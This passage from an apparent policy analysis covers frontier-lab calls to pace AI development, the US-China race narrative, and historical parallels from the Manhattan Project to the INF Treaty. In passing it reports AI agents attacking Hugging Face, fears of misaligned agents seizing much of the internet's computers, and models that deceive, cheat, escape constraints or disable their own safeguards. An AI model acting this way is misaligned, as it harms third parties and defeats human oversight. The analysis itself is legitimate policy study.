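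According to early figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind had signed the letter. xAI was notably absent. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are rough. Many of those who had not signed may never have considered the question, and senior researchers were more likely to sign than others.

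The letter is valuable evidence about competition because its signatories work inside the companies and see what gets cut. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that "margins for error will become increasingly small" under international competition. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now partly wished they were harder. But competition is also a comfortable explanation for their own companies' choices. Thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, thinks individual labs would benefit from spending much more on alignment even if nobody else did. If so, some of the shortfall comes from poor judgement, which removing the competition would not fix.

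Other supporters of AI safety thought the letter too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". Readers could take it to mean today's hacking incidents, while signatories might mean the end of humanity. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, criticised the letter for nearly the opposite reason. It found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. As of August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration. The institute called pacing a vague term and proposed a narrower version, in which companies would move resources out of particular kinds of automated research once that research passed a danger threshold. AI could still improve much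 faster than it does today.

### The heads of the companies

Amodei's views changed quickly over the year. In January he wrote, in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain. In June he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that independent experts test powerful models before release and that the government be able to block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary but didn't want to call for them before the evidence supported them.

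By September he wanted companies to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers.

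Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with the time gained by slowing down. It also means the case for pacing depends on alignment being difficult but possible within a few years.

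His plan has three parts. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, as some bank supervisors do, with access similar to an employee's, and would check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for competitors and asked governments to require the same of others, but it did not commit to slowing down alone. Letting evaluators in is still useful because a rival deciding whether to hold back needs a way to know that Anthropic is holding back too.

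*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies supported Amodei's call. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared the same safety requirements. These public statements would be embarrassing to abandon, but a chief executive who favours a slowdown if everyone joins has not yet slowed their own company's work.

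### Whether pacing protects incumbents

People may suspect that the leading companies want to slow AI down to protect their lead. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself, because it supports regulation. He also presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A competitor trying to catch up could reasonably ask why it should help preserve that advantage.

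Gan's model makes the suspicion more precise, because its best common rule is the one that maximises the labs' joint payoff, ignoring customers' gains and everyone else's losses. If all the labs slow down equally, they also arrive in the same order as before. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making such agreements, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Customers would get more computing power for existing models under Gan's rule but would wait much longer for better ones, which could include tools for curing diseases.

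A rule that benefits incumbents can still be worth having. In Gan's model, the same rule also removes most of the risk of catastrophe, which would benefit people outside the industry too. The chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer and smaller lab, also signed the letter, as did Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, another young company. Amodei's June proposal would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small firms, and it would let the government block Anthropic's own releases.

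How much a limit on AI development favors the leading company depends heavily on the limit's design. If every company may improve its models by the same amount each year, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the rule lasts. If companies may not go beyond a certain level of capability until safety research catches up, the leader has to wait while others close the gap. The second rule is much harder to explain as protection for incumbents, because a leading company that accepted it would be giving up a valuable lead.

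## Whether the United States and China are racing, and the effect on safety policy

Amodei's plan for pacing ends with an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. A common objection is that the United States is in a race with China and must not slow down. But people use "race" for different situations, which call for different policies.

In an arms race, two states build up their military power in response to each other, each trying to get ahead. In a commercial race, companies compete to win customers first. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response, even if neither wants to dominate the other. One way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if one side stopped. A company that stopped would lose customers to its competitors. If a state stopped, a rival in a security dilemma could relax,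 but a rival seeking dominance would keep building up its power.

"Winning" is ambiguous too. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military from economic victory. A country preparing for a war fought with AI has good reason to withhold its best systems from its rival and from third countries that might leak them. Economic competition is more like a race to secure oil. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* argues that an AI race has no finish line because each advance leads to another, whereas the space race had clear milestones such as the moon landing. That is true of most uses of AI, but a superintelligence that let its owner dominate everyone else would be much like a finish line, so it matters whether governments expect such a system.

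### What the United States has said and done

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the top recommendation of 32. The comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project implies an arms race.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also describes the United States as racing "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", in opening lines quoted by Asia Times. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. But according to the plan, the benefits will go to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", which depends more on how many people use American technology than on who builds superintelligence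 first. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

US chip policy fits this commercial version better than the military one. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Washington's national security experts were angry when the administration resumed sales of certain Nvidia chips to China. The administration later allowed sales of the highly capable H200 chip under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government might sell these chips to a rival if it wanted foreign developers to depend on American suppliers, but it would be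 unlikely to do so in an all-out arms race, because the chips are a main input to advanced AI.

President Trump's own statements in 2026 sound more like an arms race. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about the technology. Later that month, before a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for all AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

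### What China has said and done

American fears of losing to China go back to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plans that followed are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

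The Chinese government's spending also suggests that it isn't racing to build AGI. Transformer finds no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would require. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it would require an AI with a body that can act in the physical world.

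Chinese officials have done more about AI safety than American politicians often suggest. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, list the Communist Party leadership's 2024 proposal for an AI "security oversight system", the opening in February 2025 of a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and a July 2025 plan for global AI governance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. An essay from Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

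None of this proves that China would hold back. Beijing gains from looking like the responsible power, especially among countries that resent American chip controls. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a secret project wouldn't appear in public plans. But a project large enough to overtake the American companies would need an enormous number of advanced chips. China is short of these chips and would find it hard to hide that many.

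### A story that could make itself true

In *The most dangerous fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper he wrote with three colleagues, examines technology companies' role in this. One of those colleagues also wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the paper.

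According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Anthropic and Nvidia used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that China would fall behind, while Nvidia wanted looser ones so that the world would build on American chips.

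That flexibility is a good reason to distrust the argument when a company uses it. It doesn't show that the argument is false, because an arms manufacturer can profit from a real threat. China's plans and spending are therefore more important evidence than American lobbying.

Belief in a race could also start one. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated talk of a race as a risk separate from those of an actual race. The trust dilemma described earlier shows how this could work. In the example where a disaster is four times as bad as victory is good, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below 37%. Suppose American officials put the chance of China racing at 20%, and lobbyists persuade them that it is 50%. The United States then races, and China races in response.

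Part of this already appears to be happening. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, told Transformer about a meeting she attended in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible. It depends on governments fearing a disaster enough to be in a trust dilemma, since in a prisoner's dilemma they would race whether or not anyone misled them.

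### What is real about the contest

Some of the rivalry exists regardless of how people describe it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) judged Huawei's Ascend 910C chip comparable to leading American products and noted that it gives countries excluded from Western technology an alternative. Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months on Epoch AI's average, so the United States could lose its lead if it paused for long.

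The US military is also adopting AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that eight leading AI companies agreed in May to deploy their systems on the Department of War's classified networks, and that this makes the US military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". A Chinese general who read that would want similar systems, even if he had no interest in superintelligence.

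The greater danger concerns nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could help a state find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The rival could then no longer be sure of its ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such systems. But a government can't measure a rival's AI the way it can count missiles from satellite photographs, so it may prepare for the worst.

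Export controls produce a similar cycle. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States takes harsher measures to slow Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so Chinese pressure there would in turn alarm Washington.

The evidence best fits a commercial race, mostly among American companies, alongside a security dilemma over chips and military AI. China doesn't appear to be in an arms race for superintelligence, and American policy has been only half committed to one. This weakens premise 3 of the incompatibility argument, that great powers will race as long as they remain rivals, because the two countries have been rivals for the whole period. But China could quickly start racing if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was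 close and would determine which country dominates.

### Rules dropped, delayed and weakened

Even a mistaken belief in a race can shape law. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said this proved the decision right. But Trump had already pledged to undo Biden's rules, so competition with China was at least partly a justification here for something he wanted to do anyway.

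A draft executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026 is better evidence. It would have let developers volunteer a powerful model for up to 90 days of examination before release, so that the government and "trusted partners" could find and repair security weaknesses. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, report Trump's explanation that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

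Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks spoke to Trump in the hours before the order was derailed. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews would turn into a licensing system, slow American AI and give China the lead. Another of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation".

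Twelve days later, Trump signed a version of the order without a ceremony. It was still voluntary, but it limited the government's review to 30 days (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The argument about China therefore seems to have delayed the order by less than two weeks and may have cut the testing time from 90 days to 30. The companies' wish to release products quickly could explain the shorter period just as well. A 90-day review might also have overwhelmed the testers, since companies had recently released six models within three months.

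Since then, American leaders have generally accepted that some safety measures are needed but insisted that they must not slow the country down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI needed guardrails so that it "doesn't run away", but that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. The voluntary White House Accord followed two weeks later. Washington has been more hostile to rules that other countries would help write. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "the rejection of global governance" as official policy. Yet the Treasury secretary soon proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

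Rivalry is only one reason for this reluctance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defends a December 2025 order against state AI laws on the grounds that complying with many different laws is expensive. Companies would make that complaint even without competition from China.

### Export controls, secrecy and military demand

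The United States introduced broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. If the controls keep Chinese developers further behind, American developers have more time to work on safety without losing the lead. But the controls also make safety proposals look like a way to hold other countries back. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not become a means of denying technology. According to The Wire China, American experts have said the controls make it harder to work with China on AI governance.

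Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, which would limit both public debate and joint research. They argue for this without measurements, but there are some examples. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, so the group that compares findings on dangerous model behaviour lacks the people most likely to know about it in Chinese models. When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed AI regulation with two Chinese scientists at the US Capitol in 2026, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. An American safety researcher who depends on government funding might reasonably avoid a similar event.

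Still, the AI rivalry is much less secretive than the nuclear arms race was. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and researchers anywhere can study them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their models closed for commercial reasons, so ending the rivalry with China wouldn't make them publish the weights.

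Military demand adds to the pressure for speed. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after years of warnings about China from officials and contractors. In his January memo, Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment. Classified work is also harder for outside researchers to examine, so a fault that appears only in military use could stay hidden from the people best able to explain it.

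### When rivalry makes states more careful

Fear of a rival can also be a reason to spend on safety. A government that expects China to steal its best models will want better security at the companies that build them, and some of that security also helps against loss of control. Measures that stop a spy from copying a model's weights make it harder for the model to copy itself out of the data centre. Preventing theft also keeps models away from people who may remove their safeguards. But the same measures keep out independent safety researchers unless someone grants them access.

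National security has also given the American government a reason to test models. Officials became much more interested in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in software. The Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had agreements to test leading companies' models before release, and the June order extended this approach. The administration disliked AI regulation but found testing much easier to accept as a form of cyber defence.

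This kind of testing is narrow. Testing whether a model can break into a bank doesn't show whether it would resist correction, though the two questions overlap somewhat because a model needs some of the same skills to escape from its developer. The government also has fewer people to do the testing. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that critics thought the order offered mainly reassurance after cuts to the government's own security teams.

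Armies have their own reason to want reliable AI, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target or obeys an enemy's false instructions is worse than useless. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's leading systems. Several countries have given assurances about keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, and note that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system automated launch decisions. A weaker state that fears a surprise attack may prefer an unreliable automatic response to none. Even where military caution works, it produces intent alignment, which makes a weapon safer for its owner but not for its targets.

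### If the other great power vanished

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would compete for the same customers and researchers even without China, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is already one between American companies. In Gan's model, which has three labs and no foreign rivals, racing among the labs still accounts for most of the risk of catastrophe. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, rivalry between companies could severely reduce safety work on its own.

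However, a common rule would be easier to get. The US government could bind all three companies without worrying about who might overtake them, and opponents of regulation would lose their best argument. They could still object because of the cost of compliance or out of dislike of government. Regulation would also keep its current supporters, some of whom are on the right. In May 2026 the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged the president to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

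The American lead suggests that China is not yet the main obstacle. The lead is long enough for a short coordinated pause, though not for years of extra alignment work, and the United States has not used it to pause. A government that values the lead for its own sake might choose not to give up any of it.

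## What earlier races between great powers show

Great powers have raced before, sometimes against rivals who were doing much less than they feared. They have also made safety arrangements with their enemies, some of which lasted decades. Both kinds of case are relevant to the incompatibility argument, according to which rivals will race and, in its strongest version, no agreement between them can hold.

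### The Manhattan Project

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led part of the American atomic bomb research, warned a senior official that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans did, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its scientists were as able and well informed as his own. They were, but at about the same time Germany decided that a bomb would take more effort than it could spare, and stopped treating the work as a priority.

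By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was mostly negative and "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". By June the Secretary of War was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. In November American investigators in Europe reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The project continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan.

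Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, once it was clear there was no race with Germany. Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this about forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. If he remembered the meaning correctly, Groves already saw the Soviets as a rival while Germany was still fighting.

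The project took some safety precautions despite the hurry. The factory sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford had large safety programmes, partly because accidents cost time, and claimed injury rates 62% below those of private industry. *How to die at Los Alamos* (Wellerstein, 2015) lists the laboratory's 24 accidental deaths up to September 1946. Only four of the dead were scientists. Most of the others were people such as labourers and drivers, who died in collapsing ditches and overturned trucks. Two of the scientists died after accidents in experiments with the same plutonium core. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, and the laboratory halted such experiments only after the second death.

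People living nearby had less protection. OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, an official US history, describes the first bomb test, Trinity, as the project's most serious single safety hazard. The test's planners chose a flat stretch of desert, but documents published by the National Security Archive show that two scientists warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. Forecasters expected better weather on 18 and 19 July 1945, but the organisers set the test for the 16th because President Truman needed the result for his talks with Stalin at Potsdam. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so this pressure came from diplomacy, not from a race to build the bomb.

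AI companies have a similar reason to prevent the accidents that slow their own work, and less reason to prevent those that mainly harm outsiders. Compton inferred what a rival was probably doing from what it could do. People reason the same way today when they infer a secret Chinese superintelligence project from China's talent and ambition. An American crash programme to beat China might well continue after officials learned that China was not racing, because by then the programme would have staff, a budget and other uses.

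The Manhattan Project's leaks are a warning to anyone who hopes to build a lead in AI and then use it to work on safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that an equally well-guarded AI project would also leak its main ideas, and that rivals would be close enough behind to leave very little time for safety research at the end.

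Compton had better grounds for fear than many people have now. Germany was at war with the United States, German chemists had discovered fission, and the Allies knew little about the work that followed. Today anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese AI models.

The bomb also differed from a superintelligence in that it would do nothing until somebody set it off. The project came closest to a loss of control in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations made this look practically impossible. Teller and two colleagues later agreed in a report, but recommended further work. The physicists could settle the question fairly well on paper because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation of whether an AI will stay under control.

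### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. American intelligence then had to guess how many missiles would follow:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
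| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, a mistake similar to Compton's. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but his best evidence came from secret spy flights that had covered only part of the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. Satellite photographs disproved it the following year.

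The American buildup continued anyway, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that period, said in a speech that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He still defended the original decision because in 1961 he couldn't rule out a large Soviet buildup. The Soviets did build up later, and he acknowledged that the American buildup had probably helped to cause it.

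The clearest harm to safety was on the Soviet side, which really was behind in missiles. In October 1960 engineers were trying to launch a new missile, the R-16, before the anniversary of the revolution in November. When a fault appeared, they worked on the rocket without draining its fuel. On 24 October an engine fired on the launch pad and killed dozens of people, perhaps more than a hundred, including the head of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin. The government said he had died in a plane crash.

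Experts on AI disagree about whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners. The missile gap partly supports both views, since the Americans built too much because they were uncertain, and the Soviet engineers died because their work was rushed. But both problems came from secrecy, and a fast race seems unlikely to make states more open.

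Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that a mistaken belief could be enough to start a war. A state might attack first because it feared that AI would take away its nuclear deterrent, even if no AI could do so.

Satellite photographs could settle disputes about a rival's missiles, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what is running inside. Even a government that inspected a rival's AI system could misjudge it, because current assessments of AI capabilities are, according to Rendall and colleagues, imprecise and often wrong.

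Correcting the mistake didn't end the danger either. In October 1961 the United States announced that it was ahead. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for being behind, and the crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war. This broadly fits the 2013 race model, in which a competitor that knows it is behind has more reason to gamble.

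### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo capsule killed the American astronauts Virgil Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. Less than three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed on its return to Earth. Both countries were trying to put people on the moon first, and Kennedy had promised an American landing by the end of the decade.

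NASA's review board couldn't identify what started the fire during the Apollo launch rehearsal but thought it was probably an electrical fault. It found that the sealed cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure, vulnerable wiring and a lot of material that burned easily. The hatch opened inwards, and the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out. The planners had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous because the rocket had no fuel in it. The board wrote that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

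Schedule pressure only partly explains the Apollo 1 fire. NASA had used pure oxygen in all its earlier crewed flights without a fire, which made people complacent about a known hazard. The evidence that schedule pressure contributed is stronger for Soyuz 1. All three uncrewed test flights had gone badly wrong, and one of the rockets had exploded on the launch pad. Soviet leaders also wanted a success in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. Komarov's mission was in trouble soon after launch, when a solar panel failed to open. Investigators found that the main parachute had stuck in its container and the reserve had then tangled. A second Soyuz, which was due to launch the next day with three men aboard, probably had the same defect.

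Both countries then stopped crewed flights of their new spacecraft for more than a year. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air for launch. Soviet engineers redesigned the parachute container and flew more tests without a crew. The two programmes resumed crewed flights in October 1968, fifteen days apart. Despite the delay, NASA won the race to the moon, landing astronauts there in 1969.

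In December 1968, NASA sent three astronauts around the moon on the third flight of the Saturn V rocket, even though the second flight, that April, had suffered engine failures and severe vibration. The lunar lander was running late and NASA needed a useful mission without it, but the agency also felt renewed pressure from the Soviet Union, which officials had heard might soon fly people around the moon.

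These accidents offer some hope that a serious AI accident would make developers slow down. The Hugging Face incident had a little of this effect in 2026, when OpenAI paused its own model training. The space accidents also illustrate how hiding an accident can deprive a rival of a warning. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in an oxygen-fed fire during a ground test in 1961, and the Soviet Union hid this for 25 years. American engineers already knew about American oxygen fires, so news of his death might not have saved the Apollo crew, but it would have been harder to ignore.

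The two pauses happened to coincide, though, so neither country had to decide whether to wait while the other kept flying. The accidents also killed people who had agreed to take the risk, and left wreckage that investigators could examine. A superintelligence that escaped control might harm people who had no part in building it, and there might be no chance to correct the design afterward.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

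In 1960 members of Congress and the physicist Harold Agnew visited American nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. At one base they found bombs loaded on an ally's aircraft, with a lone American soldier standing guard. American laboratories were working on the permissive action link, a lock that disables a weapon until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for the weapons in Europe.

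The locks made unauthorised use much harder, but some commanders disliked them because a lost code or a delay could stop a weapon from working in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years. The Air Force denies this. Speed and safety conflicted even within one country's forces, although the locks did not make the weapons any less powerful.

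American officials told the Soviet Union the general idea behind the locks on American nuclear weapons because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. It is hard to know how much this influenced the controls that Soviet engineers designed. In the 1990s, however, the Clinton administration reportedly turned down a Chinese request for the technology.

Jeffrey Ding, one of the scholars whose work Hatz reviews, studied why some of this sharing worked and some failed. One side can share a simple idea in a conversation or a published speech. Sharing more complex devices takes much more trust, because engineers from both sides have to work together closely and risk revealing how their weapons work.

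Rendall and colleagues use the locks as a precedent for sharing alignment research. They expect that if one state finds a good solution and gives it away, others will adopt it, and they think the offer would show that the government making it doesn't want a race. Their argument is most plausible for general methods, such as a better way to test whether a model is hiding something, because engineers can describe such a method without handing over the model.

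But a lock on a nuclear bomb doesn't make the bomb more powerful, whereas some alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, also make AI more useful. A government might hesitate to give a rival such a method. The locks were also designed to stop people from using a bomb without authorization, but an AI might itself try to disable its safeguards.

Rival powers have also cooperated on safety since the Cold War. In *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress describe how the two countries kept working together while they clashed over trade and the South China Sea. In 2017 and 2018, for instance, the United States and China helped Ghana and Nigeria replace weapons-grade uranium in research reactors that China had supplied. Both powers had an interest in keeping that uranium from terrorists, and neither gave up any military power.

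### The INF Treaty

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed new missiles that could hit any city in Western Europe. The United States responded in 1983 by deploying missiles in Europe that could reach the western Soviet Union, including Pershing IIs that could get there in about ten minutes. Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks. Four years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

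By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, while inspectors from the other side watched. For thirteen years American inspectors were also stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty also reduced the danger of a mistaken launch, because commanders who had feared an attack that could arrive within ten minutes gained time to check whether a warning was real.

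The treaty is strong evidence that great powers can sometimes bind themselves. The Soviet Union had refused intrusive inspection for decades, then accepted it under a new leader without having been conquered or broken up. Both countries also gave up weapons they had already built and paid for, which is usually harder than agreeing not to build them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019. It had accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. Still, 31 years is much longer than the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk from AI.

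The treaty is less useful as a technical model for AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a fairly narrow range of uses, whereas armies and businesses may use identical AI. Thorough inspections of AI would require access to a rival's military and commercial secrets, which is more intrusive than measuring trucks at a factory gate. The Pershing II also had no civilian use, so banning it didn't threaten either country's economy.

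### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

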